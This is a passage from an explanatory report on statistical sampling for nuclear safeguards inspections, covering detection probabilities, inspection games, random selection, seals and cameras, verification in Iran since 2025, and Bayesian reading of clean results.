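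In their plutonium example, the chance of detection falls from 90.8% to 84.6% when the diverter takes material from more than one stratum. One of the four strata has 94 items of 3.5 kg each, and inspectors measure 51 of them. To take 8 kg from this stratum alone, the diverter must falsify at least three items, and the sample has a 90.8% chance of including at least one of three. Falsifying two items provides 7 kg with a 79% chance of detection, and the diverter can take the last kilogram from another stratum where it adds less risk.

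Finding the worst split requires a search, because the chance of detection jumps whenever the diverter needs another item. Bevill and colleagues divide the amount taken from each stratum into small steps. Trying all 810,000 relevant combinations in the enrichment example took 15 seconds. They got the same answer in under 0.3 seconds by combining the strata one at a time and discarding any split that another could match or beat on both material and risk. Either search may miss the exact worst split if it falls between steps, so the true minimum chance of detection could be slightly below the reported figure.

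Multiplying the chances of escape also requires the strata to be independent. If inspectors use the same miscalibrated instrument in two strata, they are more likely to miss the losses in both, and the product will understate the diverter's chance of escape. When the detection probabilities are estimated by simulation, their errors also carry over into the combined probability. *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the resulting error. In its example, detection probabilities of 50% and 60% in two strata combine to 80%, and standard errors of 0.2 and 0.25 percentage points in the two estimates give a standard error of about 0.15 points in the combined probability.

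### The inspection game

The manual also treats the problem as a game. The diverter decides how many items to falsify in each stratum to maximize the chance of escaping detection. The inspector chooses the sample sizes, within a limit on cost, to minimize that maximum chance. Game theorists call this a minimax problem.

Let T be the total amount of material in all strata and n the total number of checks. If every check costs the same, the solution is

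n_k = n × N_k x_k/T, where β = (1 − M/T)^n

The inspector gives each stratum a share of the checks equal to its share of the material. This makes the risk of being caught per kilogram diverted roughly equal everywhere, so a diverter gains almost nothing by switching strata.

The diverter can likewise make the inspector indifferent about which stratum to check by emptying the same fraction of items, M/T, in each one. In the fuel plant this is about 0.3%, or about 36 feed containers and 143 items in stratum 2. Every check then has the same 0.3% chance of finding an empty item. In the game, the diverter's best strategy is therefore to take a little from every stratum, as the objection supposed, but the chance of escaping detection is still only 5%.

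For the fuel plant, the equation gives a total of about 1,002 checks. After rounding, the samples are 479, 477, 3, 15, 8, 15 and 8. (The manual prints 15 for strata 5 and 7, but its formula gives 8.) Only the first two differ from the IAEA formula's samples, by less than 2%.

The two methods agree because both reduce to the earlier rule of thumb, n_k ≈ −ln β × N_k x_k/M. The IAEA formula reduces to it when each item holds a small part of the goal quantity M, and the game solution when M is a small part of the plant's stock. A feed container holds 1/75 of M, and M is about 1/335 of the stock. With large plutonium items, both approximations may be poor.

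### Whether the price of a check matters

Checks rarely cost the same in every stratum. The manual also gives the game's solution for unequal costs, and the sample sizes are the same as for equal costs. It concludes that once M and β are fixed, "the cost of inspection plays no role" in planning.

Each stratum that could supply M needs its full sample, however long its checks take. Suppose that a check takes ten minutes in the feed stratum and five minutes elsewhere. The full plan of 994 checks then takes 122 hours, 78 of them on the feed. If an inspector halved the feed sample to 235 and made more of the quicker checks instead, a diverter who took all 1,500 kg from the feed would escape 23% of the time, and extra checks in other strata would not change that. The proof shows that the full samples are also enough when the diverter splits the diversion among strata.

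Stratum 3 is an exception in principle, because it can't supply M by itself. The inspector could skip its three checks by making the other samples large enough to detect the loss of the remaining 300 kg. But this would raise the number of checks elsewhere from 991 to about 4,700, so it would make sense only if the three checks were extraordinarily expensive.

The manual's claim also assumes that the inspector has already chosen the kind of check. If several instruments can verify the same stratum, many combinations may give the same detection probability, and cost is a good reason to prefer one over another.

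### Planning with a fixed budget

In practice, inspectors may have a fixed amount of time and have to accept the β that results. Their time and resources may be limited physically or by the terms of the agreement (Avenhaus and Canty, *Attributes Sampling*, 1996).

If the inspector at the fuel plant has 61 hours instead of 122, the solution to the game is to halve every sample, which raises the chance of missing the diversion from 5% to about 22%. The worst response would be to maximise the number of checks by skipping the feed stratum. The inspector could then make 732 checks instead of 497, but would have no chance of detecting a diverter who took everything from the feed. The time each check takes therefore affects the detection probability the inspector can reach in the hours available, but each stratum's share of the checks still depends on its share of the material.

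The manual uses a different rule for the accurate measurements used to calculate the difference statistic, D. It fixes the total number of measurements and divides them among the strata to minimize the variance of D. If one measured item in stratum k contributes a random variance of s_k², and the inspector measures n_k items there, the random variance of D is the sum of s_k²/n_k over all strata. This sum is smallest when each n_k is proportional to s_k.

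This is why the feed stratum gets only eight of the fuel plant's 39 measurements for D (21%), but 47% of the crude checks. A better estimate in one stratum can compensate for a worse one elsewhere, which isn't possible with crude checks because a check in one stratum will never find an empty container in another.

Cost affects the best division of measurements for D. When the cost per measurement differs between strata, the standard result in sampling theory is to make n_k proportional to s_k divided by the square root of that cost. The manual mentions cost and the material's attractiveness to a diverter as possible considerations, but its formula includes neither.

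Bevill and colleagues suggest using their search for the worst split to reallocate a fixed budget, which could help at the enrichment plant. The worst split there uses only depleted and enriched cylinders, so adding measurements of natural uranium would leave the overall minimum at 11.2%. An inspector looking at each stratum separately would probably add them, because natural uranium has the lowest detection probability of the three strata.

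### Items inside containers

Sometimes the items are packed in larger containers, and opening a container takes more effort than checking an item inside it. The inspector can then sample in two stages, first choosing the containers and then some of the items in each.

A store might hold 100 boxes of 20 cans each, and a diverter might need to empty 20 cans to obtain M. If an inspector picks 200 cans at random from the full list of 2,000, the chance of detection is about 88%. The inspector could save work by opening only ten boxes and checking all 200 cans inside. This plan has a 90% chance of detection if the diverter has emptied one can in each of 20 boxes, but only a 10% chance if all 20 empty cans are in the same box.

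If a diverter concentrates all the defects in one box, the chance of detection can't exceed the share of boxes that the inspector opens, so opening fewer boxes reduces the protection against this strategy. Checking two cans in every box would still mean checking 200 cans, but the chance of detection would be at least about 88% wherever the defects were.

Two-stage sampling also affects measurement accuracy, even when nobody is cheating. An industry standard, *Standard Practice for Sampling Special Nuclear Materials in Multi-Container Lots* (1987), helps planners decide how many containers to sample to minimise random error in the lot's measured total. Suppose concentrations vary by 2% between containers and by 1% between samples from the same container. With one sample from each of 12 containers, the average has an error of about 0.6%, compared with about 1.2% for four samples from each of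 three containers.

Operators sometimes apply one measured concentration to a whole batch, so any error in that figure affects every item. The IAEA manual therefore assumes that inspectors spread their measurements as evenly as possible across batches. Once they have measured an item from every batch, further measurements no longer reduce the error from these shared concentrations, and the manual treats it as systematic.

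### SAMPLAN and a leaner national plan

The IAEA now handles these trade-offs with a software toolkit called SAMPLAN. *SAMPLAN*, a paper by its developers Bevill, Binner and Norman, explains that the software seeks a combination of checks that achieves the required detection probability with the least overall burden, counting inspection time, shipping fees, laboratory work and disruption at the plant.

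South Korea has studied a different way to save effort in its national inspections, which it strengthened after the IAEA adopted a State-level approach for the country. In *Evaluation of the Revised Sampling Planning Method for National Safeguards Inspection*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) replace the IAEA's approximation with an exact hypergeometric calculation and drop another simplification based on regression analysis. Earlier work indicated that this could reduce either the total sample or the number of the more accurate measurements, without changing β.

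Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on an invented inventory for a fuel fabrication plant. In three of their four scenarios, the diverter takes one significant quantity from a single stratum, through gross, partial or bias defects. In the fourth, the diverter splits the same amount between two strata using gross defects. They report that the revised method met the required detection probability with small samples.

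The fourth scenario is an important test because the multiplication proof depends on the approximation that the revised method removes. The IAEA formula makes samples slightly too large for a removal from one stratum, and this margin keeps the chance of a miss at or below β when the diverter splits the removal across strata. Exact samples don't have this margin, and the loss of protection is greatest when the diverter would have to empty a large share of the items in a stratum.

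If there are several stores of 20 drums each and M amounts to ten drums, the exact method requires four checks in each store for a 95% chance of detection, and the IAEA formula requires six. With four checks per store, the chance of detection is 95.7% if all ten empty drums are in one store, 92.1% if five are in each of two stores, and 89% if one is in each of ten stores. With six checks per store, it is at least 95% however the empty drums are distributed.

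The effect is much smaller in larger strata. The manual's plan for 360 containers of mixed-oxide powder has 48 checks, whereas the exact calculation for 22 defects gives 45. With two such strata and 45 checks in each, splitting the removal evenly between them raises the chance of a miss from 4.8% to 5.1%. None of the four scenarios includes a split that combines gross and bias defects, the kind that most reduced the chance of detection at the enrichment plant.

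## Choosing the items so that the operator cannot predict them

Every detection probability so far assumes that the inspector draws at random from a complete list, and that the operator can't change anything once the draw has begun. If the operator can predict or influence which items the inspector will check, the detection probability calculated for a given sample size is wrong.

Suppose 72 of the 360 containers of mixed-oxide powder stand behind heavy equipment, and inspectors never ask the operator to bring them out. A diverter needs only 22 containers to collect 8 kg of plutonium, so all 22 can come from those 72. The inspector checks 46 of the other 288 and reports a 95% chance of detection. The true chance is zero, and would be zero even if the inspector checked all 288.

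Records of past samples can reveal whether inspectors have been avoiding the 72 hard-to-reach containers. A random draw of 46 containers from 360 includes about nine of the 72 on average, and the chance that it includes none is about 1 in 60,000. To prevent such avoidance, an inspector who draws a hard-to-reach container has to insist on access or report it as unverified. Replacing it with a convenient one would again leave the 72 containers unchecked.

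### Fixing the list

The operator has to hand over the itemised list, including each item's location, before the draw. Otherwise, the operator could see which items the inspector had selected and correct only the records for those items.

Inspectors then count the items and compare them with the list. An item in the store but not on the list can never be sampled. Leaving an emptied container off the list doesn't hide the loss, because the declared total then falls short of the plant's books. A diverter gains more by listing one full container twice under different numbers, so that the total looks right although a container is missing. Counting exposes this, because inspectors find 359 containers for 360 lines. Tagging each container during the count stops the operator from moving one to another room to be counted again.

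The totals can also agree, by accident or design, even when the list is wrong, for example if one listed container doesn't exist and one real container is unlisted. Inspectors therefore need to match individual items from the list to the store and from the store to the list.

### Drawing the numbers

The IAEA manual warns inspectors not to pick items by judgement, because people find it hard to avoid patterns. Instead, they number the items from 1 to N and use random numbers to select them. In the manual's example, an inspector who needs 48 of the 360 powder containers starts at an arbitrary point in a table of random digits and reads three digits at a time. The inspector ignores anything above 360 and any number that has already come up. Three repeats occur, so the inspector must read 51 numbers between 1 and 360 to get 48 different ones.

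Checking items at a fixed interval is easier but much less safe. If the inspector picks a random starting point among the first eight containers and then checks every eighth one, each container has a one-in-eight chance of selection. But this divides the containers into eight fixed groups of 45, and the inspector checks one whole group. A diverter who knows the interval can empty 22 containers from the same group and face a 12.5% chance of detection, compared with 95% if the inspector checked 45 containers chosen at random.

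For items stacked in rows, the manual describes a method called skip sampling, which uses random gaps. In its example, an inspector choosing 65 of 1,200 items skips two and checks the next, skips 12 and checks the next, then skips 16 and checks the next, and so on. The inspector can walk along the rows without searching for item numbers, and the operator can't predict which item the inspector will check next.

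The manual also has a method for pocket calculators. The inspector chooses a decimal between 0 and 1 as a seed, multiplies it by 997, keeps the part after the decimal point, and repeats the process with the result. For the 360 containers, the inspector works with three digits and halves each result, so that fewer numbers exceed 360. The manual's seed of 0.298 gives 0.106, which selects container 53. The next container selected is 341.

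According to the manual, the underlying generator passed standard tests of randomness, but with a three-digit seed its sequence repeats too soon. Starting from 0.298, it repeats after 100 numbers, only 72 of which are 360 or lower, so the other 288 containers could never be in the sample. The operator doesn't know the seed, but a diverter who knew the method could empty 22 of those 72 containers, because more than 60% of the usable seeds select none of the 22. This would cut the chance of detection from about 95% to below 40%. A seven-digit seed ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 avoids the problem because the sequence then repeats only after 500,000 numbers.

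Inspectors can also have a computer print the selection before they travel. The manual tells them never to use the same set of numbers twice at one facility. If they did, an operator who had seen the first sample of 48 would know that the other 312 containers were safe to empty.

### Between the draw and the measurement

A random sample of 46 powder containers includes, on average, about three of the 22 empty ones. If the operator learns the selection several hours before the measurements, a diverter only has to refill those three with powder from containers that the inspector didn't select. The inspector then finds nothing wrong with the sample, although the store is still short by 8 kg.

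Inspectors therefore have to measure a item after the draw before the operator has time to repair a defect in it. They can reveal one item at a time, go straight to it and keep it in view until they have measured it. If a measurement has to wait, they can seal the item. A second, unexpected draw can expose a substitution that has already happened, because the containers that supplied the replacement powder now hold less than declared.

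The operator might also lead the inspector to the wrong container. The inspector needs to check the item's number and location against the list and, preferably, check for a mark that the operator can't copy. Similarly, inspectors under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia confirm a missile silo's coordinates by satellite navigation before they look inside (Patton and Podvig, 2025, *Verification Without a Treaty*).

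### Material borrowed from another site

A state can also defeat a random sample by moving material between sites. Suppose it has two stores of ten plutonium drums each and has emptied two drums in the first. Before inspectors visit the first store, the operator replaces the empty drums with two full ones from the second, then moves the full drums back before the inspectors visit the second store. The inspectors could open all ten drums at each store without finding anything wrong.

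If two teams inspect both stores at the same time, the state has only 18 full drums to show them. Opening seven drums in each store then gives at least a 91% chance of detection, wherever the two empty drums are. But the inspectorate needs enough people and instruments to be in both places at once.

Unannounced access can achieve something similar with one team, if the inspectors get in before the operator can bring material from elsewhere. If the drive between the stores takes four hours, two hours' notice is safe but a day's isn't. Marks that the operator can't remove or copy also help, because inspectors at the second store would recognise the drums they saw at the first.

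### Random visits and mailbox declarations

At a fuel plant, containers arrive and leave all year, so many are never there during the annual inventory. Inspectors could check some of these by visiting on random days, but an operator who saw them arrive could make that day's records accurate. To prevent this, a short-notice random inspection scheme requires the operator to declare what each item contains before knowing whether inspectors will come to check it. The operator must then keep the item available for an agreed time.

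*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, by staff from the IAEA and Westinghouse's nuclear fuel division in Columbia, South Carolina, describes a trial of this approach at a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel. Because the operator can't tell which declarations inspectors will check, inspectors can use the results to draw conclusions about all the declarations, including those filed when no inspector was present.

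The operator files the declarations in a secure electronic "mailbox", which fixes their content and time. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) reports that some plants that process loose material had used mailboxes over the previous two decades to verify receipts, production and shipments. It proposes combining daily declarations with cameras and random visits at centrifuge enrichment plants, where existing methods needed strengthening to detect undeclared production of low-enriched uranium.

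The chance of detection depends on how often inspectors come and how long items have to stay. Suppose inspectors have a 4% chance of visiting on any working day, or about ten visits a year, and each item stays for five working days. The chance that inspectors arrive while a particular item is still there is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. A diverter who files all the false declarations on one day therefore faces at most an 18% chance of detection, however many items the inspectors check. Keeping items for ten days raises this limit to 34%, but the operator needs more storage space and has to wait longer to use the material.

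Spreading the false declarations over time would be a mistake for the diverter. If the diverter filed them in ten separate weeks, the chance that at least one visit would coincide with a false declaration would be 87%. The same reasoning applies to any checks at random times, including proposed audits of data centers.

### Random numbers that both sides can trust

In an ordinary IAEA inspection, the inspector draws the sample alone. The state might suspect that the inspector deliberately chose sensitive items and only claimed to draw them at random. If the operator drew the sample, the inspector would have a better reason for suspicion than the state has.

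The two sides can solve this by making the random choice together. To choose one of 360 containers, each side secretly writes down a number from 1 to 360 and seals it in an envelope. They then open the envelopes and add the numbers, subtracting 360 if the total is above 360. If the inspector wrote 212 and the operator wrote 301, they would check container 153. Every container has the same chance of being chosen as long as at least one side picks its number at random and neither sees the other's number first. The rules have to treat a refusal to open an envelope as a failed inspection, because otherwise whoever opens second could refuse in order to avoid an unwelcome result.

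Patton and Podvig consider public sources of random numbers for a case with no inspectors. In their scenario, a state promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of its 300 silos. Every six months, it opens a randomly chosen silo from the 200 it claims are empty, so that commercial satellites can look inside. The state could take the number from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number every 30 or 60 seconds. The University of Chile runs one that uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport. A multinational lottery such as EuroMillions would also work, since it broadcasts its draws and several countries keep the results.

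In this plan, the draw is held one day before the demonstration. Patton and Podvig judge that this leaves too little time to remove a missile, although they estimate that taking off the section with the warheads would take only several hours and removing the rest would take about as long. A shorter gap would be safer, unless satellites watched the silo during it.

### Committing to a list without showing it

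The state in this scenario doesn't want to reveal which silos hold missiles, but it still has to fix its list before the draw. It can do so with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work out an unknown text from its string, or find two texts that give the same string. The state publishes a hash for each of the 200 entries. After the draw, it reveals the selected entries, and anyone can recalculate their hashes to check that the state hasn't changed them.

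Each entry also includes a secret random number, because an observer could otherwise hash the names of all 300 silos and look for matches. Patton and Podvig's illustration uses ten-digit numbers and shows only eight characters of each hash. A real system would need longer random numbers and more characters of each hash. With modern computers, an observer could try every ten-digit number for every silo in about three trillion calculations, and the state could find a false entry that matched eight characters in about four billion.

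Observers can't tell from the hashes whether the state has listed the same silo twice. Suppose it has loaded 150 silos, so only 150 are empty. It could fill the 200 lines by listing 50 of the empty silos twice, and every silo it opened would be empty. As a precaution, the state has to reveal two entries at each draw, but the chance that they name the same silo is only about 1 in 400. Over ten years of demonstrations, the chance of exposing a duplicate this way is about 5%. It would rise to about 80% if the state had to keep the same list throughout, because observers could then compare all the revealed entries, but the plan allows the state to issue a new list whenever it wants.

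Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose a different structure that rules out duplicates, for a possible declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites. They divide the map into 151,200 points and give each point exactly one entry, which either describes a site or records that nothing is there. They hash the entries, then hash the results in pairs until a single hash represents the whole declaration. North Korea could hand over that hash at the start of negotiations and reveal sites later, one at a time, without exposing the others.

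This structure also helps inspectors find sites that North Korea left out. If the United States suspected such a site, it could name the coordinates and North Korea would have to open that entry. If the entry described a site, inspectors could visit it later. If it was blank, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. Philippe and colleagues note that confidence would grow faster if inspectors could pick sites at random, though North Korea might prefer to begin with the less sensitive ones.

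The state can show that a declaration is recent by including in each entry a random number supplied by the other side. If it makes declarations regularly, it can sign each new one together with a hash of the previous one, so that it can't later change earlier declarations.

The remaining difficulty is checking the whole list while it stays hidden. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines hidden commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. The system was designed to track warheads, but a proof of this kind could in principle show that 200 hidden entries name 200 different silos. It couldn't show that the silos were empty, so the random checks would still be necessary.

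### Whether suspicious items deserve more checks

Giving every item an equal chance of selection ignores what the inspector knows about the items. Corrected records or a location near a loading door might make some containers more suspicious. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, work out how to use such knowledge when there is exactly one target and the searcher knows each item's probability of being the target.

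If the searcher can rank the items by suspicion, checking the most suspicious first is fastest on average. Suppose ten of 100 drums share half the risk equally and the other 90 share the rest. Checking those ten first takes 30.5 checks on average, compared with 50.5 in random order.

The answer changes if the searcher can't control the order and may check the same item again, as with passengers at a checkpoint. The searcher then does best by making each item's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its risk. Each of the ten drums is nine times as risky as one of the others, so it should have three times the chance of selection. The average search then takes 80 checks instead of 100. If the chance were proportional to the risk itself, the average would still be 100, because the searcher would waste checks on the same few drums.

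These results treat the risks as known and fixed, but a diverter can respond to the inspection plan. If inspectors always checked the same ten suspicious drums, a diverter would empty others and never be caught. Weighting items by the amount of material they contain is safer, as in the inspection game, where each stratum's share of the checks equals its share of the material.

Inspectors can still act on suspicion if they keep the random sample intact. Suppose the inspector of the powder store used 20 of the 46 checks on suspicious containers and drew the other 26 at random from the rest. A diverter who correctly guessed which containers looked suspicious and avoided them would face an 84% chance of detection instead of 95%. If the inspector added the 20 checks to the 46 random ones, that diverter would still face at least a 95% chance.

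## Using seals and cameras to check fewer items

In the store of 360 powder containers, an inspector needs 36 measurements to have a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. An inspector who relies on measurement alone has to repeat all 36 at every inventory, even if nobody has opened a container since the previous inventory.

Inspectors can avoid most of this work if they have unbroken evidence that an earlier result still holds, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. The evidence comes from containment and surveillance. Containment means physical barriers, such as walls and containers, that prevent anyone from reaching or moving items undetected. Surveillance means watching the items, in person or with recording devices. At the next inventory, inspectors examine the seals and recordings and re-measure only a few items.

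### What seals and cameras record

A seal should show whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't stop them from opening it. The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes two types. Passive seals have no electronics and work only once. Each has a number and unique markings, so that inspectors can recognise a substitute. Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop, such as a fibre-optic cable, and logs each time it opens or closes. Inspectors can read some active seals remotely.

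Checking a seal also involves examining the wire and the container, because a diverter could cut through the bottom of a drum and leave the seal untouched.

Cameras take pictures at fixed or random intervals, or when something triggers them. The interval has to suit the activity inspectors want to detect. If removing a container takes ten minutes in view of the camera, a picture every five minutes will capture it. If a diverter can do it in four minutes, the chance of a picture falls to 80%. A diverter who knows the timing can avoid being photographed, though random intervals make this harder.

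### Single and dual systems

In a single system, at least one device covers each plausible way of removing the material. In a dual system, two devices cover each way, and the IAEA's 2001 glossary requires them to work independently and share no vulnerability to tampering or failure. Two different types of seal could qualify, or a seal and a camera, but not two cameras on the same power supply, because one power cut could disable both.

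The IAEA normally uses dual systems for material that is difficult to verify, because the extra confidence reduces the need to measure it again. Neither edition of the glossary gives a re-measurement percentage for single or dual systems. The example below assumes that the IAEA's low verification level, 20%, is enough for items under seal.

### Three hundred sealed containers

Suppose that inspectors have verified and individually sealed 300 of the 360 powder containers. The other 60 are in use and have no seals. A diverter still has to empty 22 containers to collect 8 kg, so the IAEA formula gives three samples:

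| Check | Containers in the group | Intended chance of detection | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-measure sealed containers | 300 | 20% | 4 |
| Measure unsealed containers | 60 | 90% | 6 |
| Examine seals | 300 | 90% | 30 |

The inspector makes ten measurements and 30 seal checks instead of 36 measurements. This saves effort if checking a seal is much easier than measuring a container of plutonium powder.

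If the inspector recognises every defeated seal, the 30 seal checks have about a 90% chance of detecting a diverter who empties 22 sealed containers. The four measurements alone have a 26% chance, which is above the intended 20% because the formula gives 3.03 and the inspector rounds up. If the inspector draws the two samples separately, the combined chance of a miss is

(1 − 30/300)²² × (1 − 4/300)²² = 0.098 × 0.744 = 0.073

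The chance of detection is therefore about 93%. If a diverter took everything from the unsealed containers, the chance would be at least 90%, so diversion from either group would probably be detected.

The four measurements are useful even when the seals are perfect, because an intact seal is only evidence that nothing was removed after inspectors attached it. Suppose the diverter had emptied the 22 containers before then, and the original inspection, planned at the 90% level, had missed them. Every seal would be intact, and only re-measurement could reveal the loss. With four new measurements a year, the chance of finding it within five years is about 77%.

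### When a defeated seal looks intact

A diverter might open a seal and close it again without leaving a visible trace, or replace it with a copy. Let s be the chance that an inspector who examines a defeated seal recognises it. If each seal gives the inspector a separate chance, the probability of missing the diversion becomes

(1 − 30s/300)²² × (1 − 4/300)²²

This is the earlier formula for imperfect instruments, with s in place of q, multiplied by the chance that the four measurements also miss.

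Seals of the same type, however, may share a weakness. A diverter who has found a good way to defeat one can use it on all 22, and the inspector may then recognise all the defeated seals or none of them. In that case, s is the chance that the diverter's method leaves a trace the inspector can recognise. The two assumptions give very different results:

| Chance of recognising a defeated seal (s) | Chance of detection if each seal is a separate chance | Chance of detection if one method works on all seals or none |
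|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 93% |
| 90% | 91% | 86% |
| 50% | 76% | 59% |
| 20% | 52% | 39% |
| 0% | 26% | 26% |

If each seal gives an independent chance of detection, examining more of them solves the problem. At s = 50%, checking all 300 seals makes detection almost certain. If the seals share a weakness, checking all 300 rather than 30 raises the chance of detection only from 59% to 63%. Six extra measurements instead would raise it to 74%, because they don't depend on the seals. If the seals were worthless, the inspector would need to measure 30 of the sealed containers for a 90% chance of detection. Adding the six unsealed ones brings the total to 36, the same as without seals.

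A second, independent type of seal also raises the chance of detection. Suppose each container has both types, and the diverter has a 50% chance of being able to defeat each type without a trace. The chance of being able to defeat both is 25%, and the chance of detection rises from 59% to 76%. If the same method worked on both types, the second seal would not improve detection.

The number of containers behind each seal also affects the sample size, as it did for cans packed in boxes. If the operator keeps the 300 containers in ten crates of 30, with one seal on each crate, a diverter can take all 22 by defeating a single seal. The inspector then has to examine nine of the ten seals for a 90% chance of checking the defeated one.

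### Evidence on reliability

These calculations need a realistic value of s, but the IAEA's glossaries give no failure rates for seals or cameras. They describe how IAEA staff or outside experts check equipment for weaknesses that an adversary could exploit, and how the IAEA must validate and authorise each system before using it for safeguards. These procedures can expose a bad design, but passing them doesn't establish that inspectors will recognise 90% or 99% of defeated seals in the field.

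A camera surveillance system can produce many thousands of images, and an inspector may overlook the important ones. Software can select images that show movement in chosen parts of the scene. According to the 2001 glossary, this shortens the review considerably and has been shown to identify relevant activity more reliably, but the glossary gives no figure for the improvement in reliability.

It is therefore hard to defend an overall detection probability for a plan that combines seals with measurements. The IAEA's 1982 manual discussed the combined effectiveness of containment, surveillance and accounting in its final chapter, which covered developments still in progress. Meeting an inspection requirement isn't a substitute for this probability. The IAEA's 2014 document acknowledges that the Safeguards Criteria listed activities without their objectives, so inspections had focused more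 on completing the activities than on achieving the objectives.

### After a seal breaks or a camera fails

The IAEA accepts a result from a containment and surveillance system only if the devices worked as specified, their data support the operator's declaration, and there is no sign of tampering. In a dual system, both devices must meet these conditions. A broken seal or failed lighting can make the result unacceptable, and inspectors must then follow up as the facility's plan requires. Normal work that the operator declared in advance may make the result inconclusive.

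Neither outcome proves that anyone has removed material. Someone may have broken a seal by accident or in an emergency. In that case, the operator or state has to notify the IAEA by the fastest means available, unless they have agreed otherwise. Inspectors resolve the question by verifying the material itself.

For one broken seal, this could mean measuring one container. If 100 of the 300 seals became unusable, the inspector could move those containers into the unsealed group. The plan would then require 16 measurements among the 160 unsealed containers and three among the 200 still sealed, along with 20 seal checks. Total measurements would rise from ten to 19. If the store had relied on one camera instead of individual seals, a single failure could make all 36 measurements necessary again.

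### Material that is hard to reach

Spent fuel in dry storage is the most difficult to re-measure. The operator has sealed the assemblies in a metal canister with a heavy outer shell. In a report on storing spent fuel for 50 to 100 years or more, Argonne National Laboratory notes that newer casks may hold up to 33 assemblies from a pressurised-water reactor. At 9 kg of plutonium per assembly, as in the earlier pond example, one such cask contains about 37 significant quantities.

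A diverter therefore needs to open only one cask. If a site has 50 casks, inspectors must open ten for even a 20% chance of choosing that one, and 45 for a 90% chance. The low verification level saved a great deal of work in the powder store, but opening ten casks would still be a major operation. This is a strong reason to use dual systems on casks, as well as the stricter checks before the operator closes them.

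The 2022 glossary describes a system that could help at this stage by comparing the operator's declarations with data from safeguards equipment in near real time. When they match, the system can notify the operator, who can then go ahead with an irreversible step, such as welding a canister shut. Inspectors can also place a seal between a cask and an immovable object, so that nobody has to lift the cask to examine its underside.

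The equipment has to last as long as the storage, or inspectors have to replace it without losing continuity. Argonne recommends planning for periodic replacement, using ultrasonic seals that signal tampering in real time, and recording a "fingerprint" of each cask that remains usable for decades. It also recommends designing casks so that inspectors can verify their contents. Relying more on remote monitoring would reduce the need for visits but make a long gap in the data more serious.

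### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Iran has not let IAEA inspectors return to the affected sites. In a report circulated on 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's declared highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, meaning that it lacked the evidence to tell whether Iran had diverted any.

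By the time of the report, inspectors had missed about 17 of the monthly checks due for such material. Satellite images are a poor substitute for these checks. In February, Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched material. The IAEA said that it could not confirm the nature or purpose of activity at two enrichment sites, Natanz and Fordow, without access.

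Inspectors also lack an up-to-date list to sample from. Iran's safeguards agreement requires a special report on the location and status of its nuclear material after events such as attacks, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*. The IAEA considers this report indispensable. Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but says Iran can't suspend its obligations.

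If inspectors return, they will first need a new declaration of which items should be there and where. An intact seal on an undamaged container could still support an earlier measurement of that container. For the rest, the reduced 20% level would no longer be justified, and inspectors would have to count, identify and measure the material again at the full level. New measurements could show what was present on the day of the inspection, but not when any missing material had left or where it had gone.

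## What a clean sample or a failed item shows

Suppose inspectors check 36 of the 360 powder containers, enough for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, and all 36 are as declared. The 90% is the chance of finding an empty container if 22 of the 360 were empty, not the chance that nothing is missing. The chance that 22 are empty despite a clean sample also depends on how likely a diversion was before the inspection.

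### How much a clean result changes the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. If a diverter has taken the full 8 kg from 50 of 1,000 stores like this one, the chance of diversion before the inspection, known as the prior, is 5%. A plan with a 90% chance of detection finds 45 of the 50 diversions and misses five. The 950 stores with nothing missing also pass, so 955 stores have clean results, and five of those, or about 0.5%, are missing 8 kg.

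Under a plan with a 20% detection probability, inspectors find only ten of the 50 diversions. The other 40 are among the 990 stores with clean results, so about 4% of those stores are missing 8 kg, only slightly less than the original 5%.

If p is the prior and β the chance of a miss, the probability of a diversion after a clean result is

pβ / (pβ + 1 − p)

A clean result multiplies the odds of diversion by β, so a 90% plan cuts them by 90% and a 20% plan by only 20%. If the prior probability of diversion were 50% instead of 5%, a clean result would leave a 9% chance of diversion under the 90% plan and 44% under the 20% plan. A clean result under the 90% plan means a 90% chance that nothing is missing only if the prior is about 53%.

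The β in this formula has to be the chance of missing the particular kind of diversion being considered. The manual's sample of 48 containers has a 4% chance of missing 22 empty ones, but with a crude instrument it has a 52% chance of missing the removal of a tenth of the material from each of 214 containers. For that kind of diversion, a clean result lowers a 5% prior probability of diversion only to 2.7%.

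### Smaller removals

A diverter who wants less than 8 kg has to empty fewer containers, so a clean result from the 36 checks is weaker evidence against smaller removals. The last column assumes a 5% prior for each amount taken separately:

| Plutonium taken | Containers emptied | Chance of detection | Chance of this removal after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 22 | 91% | 0.5% |
| 4 kg | 11 | 69% | 1.6% |
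| 2 kg | 6 | 47% | 2.7% |
| 1 kg | 3 | 27% | 3.7% |
| 0.375 kg | 1 | 10% | 4.5% |

The IAEA manual has a way to describe a clean result without a prior. It calculates an upper limit, U, on the number of defects in the stratum:

U = 0.5(1 − β^(1/n))(2N − n + 1)

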